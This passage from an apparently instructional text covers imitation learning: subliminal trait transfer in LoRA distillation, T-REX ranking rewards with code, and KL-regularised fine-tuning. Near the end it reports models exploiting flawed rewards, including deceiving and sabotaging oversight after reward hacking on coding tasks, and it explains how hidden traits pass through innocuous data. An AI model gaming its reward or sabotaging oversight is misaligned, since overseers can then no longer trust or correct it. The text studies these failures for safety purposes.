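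Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, whose rank determines how complex it can be. In their tests on open models, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

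The system prompt also affected transfer. The student, a Qwen model, originally named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in many settings, but they do not rule it out for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

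In distillation, reading or filtering the teacher's text may therefore not be enough to catch unwanted traits. On-policy distillation can pass on visible habits, such as never finishing an answer, but here the trait does not appear in the text. It is safer to test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its output, and to test the student with the same system prompt as in training.

### Doing better than the expert

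A learner that always chooses the most common action can avoid random mistakes in the demonstrations, but it cannot discover a strategy that nobody demonstrated. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a learner without access to the environment cannot test actions missing from its data. To go beyond the demonstrations, it needs a way to judge new behaviour.

Rankings can supply one. T-REX, a 2019 method by Brown and colleagues, learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has ordered from worst to best. If two trajectories have total rewards R_w and R_b, the model gives the second a probability of exp(R_b)/(exp(R_w) + exp(R_b)) of being the better one. Training minimises the log loss of the known order:

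```python
def ranking_loss(reward, worse, better):
    r_worse = reward(worse).sum()
    r_better = reward(better).sum()
    return F.softplus(r_worse - r_better)
```

With total rewards of 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to achieve a high learned reward, and that policy may be better than any of the demonstrations.

Rankings also help distinguish goals from mistakes. If the driver sincerely ranks a paved route above an unpaved one, a reward that prefers unpaved roads no longer fits. But the learned reward may be wrong outside the range of the examples. If the drives were at 10, 20 and 30 miles per hour and the fastest ranked highest, the reward may still increase with speed at 60, where the car would leave the road.

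Further reinforcement learning on a known reward avoids this guesswork. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, first learned from human games and then improved by playing for wins. Few everyday tasks have such a clear measure of success, and a model can exploit flaws in the reward. The student model of Wiliński and colleagues did this by writing longer answers. When Wang and colleagues trained models that exploited flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, the models deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

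Training of this kind also weakens the expert's restraint. Designers often limit the change with a penalty on the KL divergence from the imitator, π₀. For a single decision with reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose the imitator takes a harmful action once in a million decisions, and a faulty reward gives this action 1 and every other action 0. The optimised policy takes the action about three times in a million with β = 1, 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. The penalty preserves the expert's restraint only if β is large enough compared with the possible errors in the reward.
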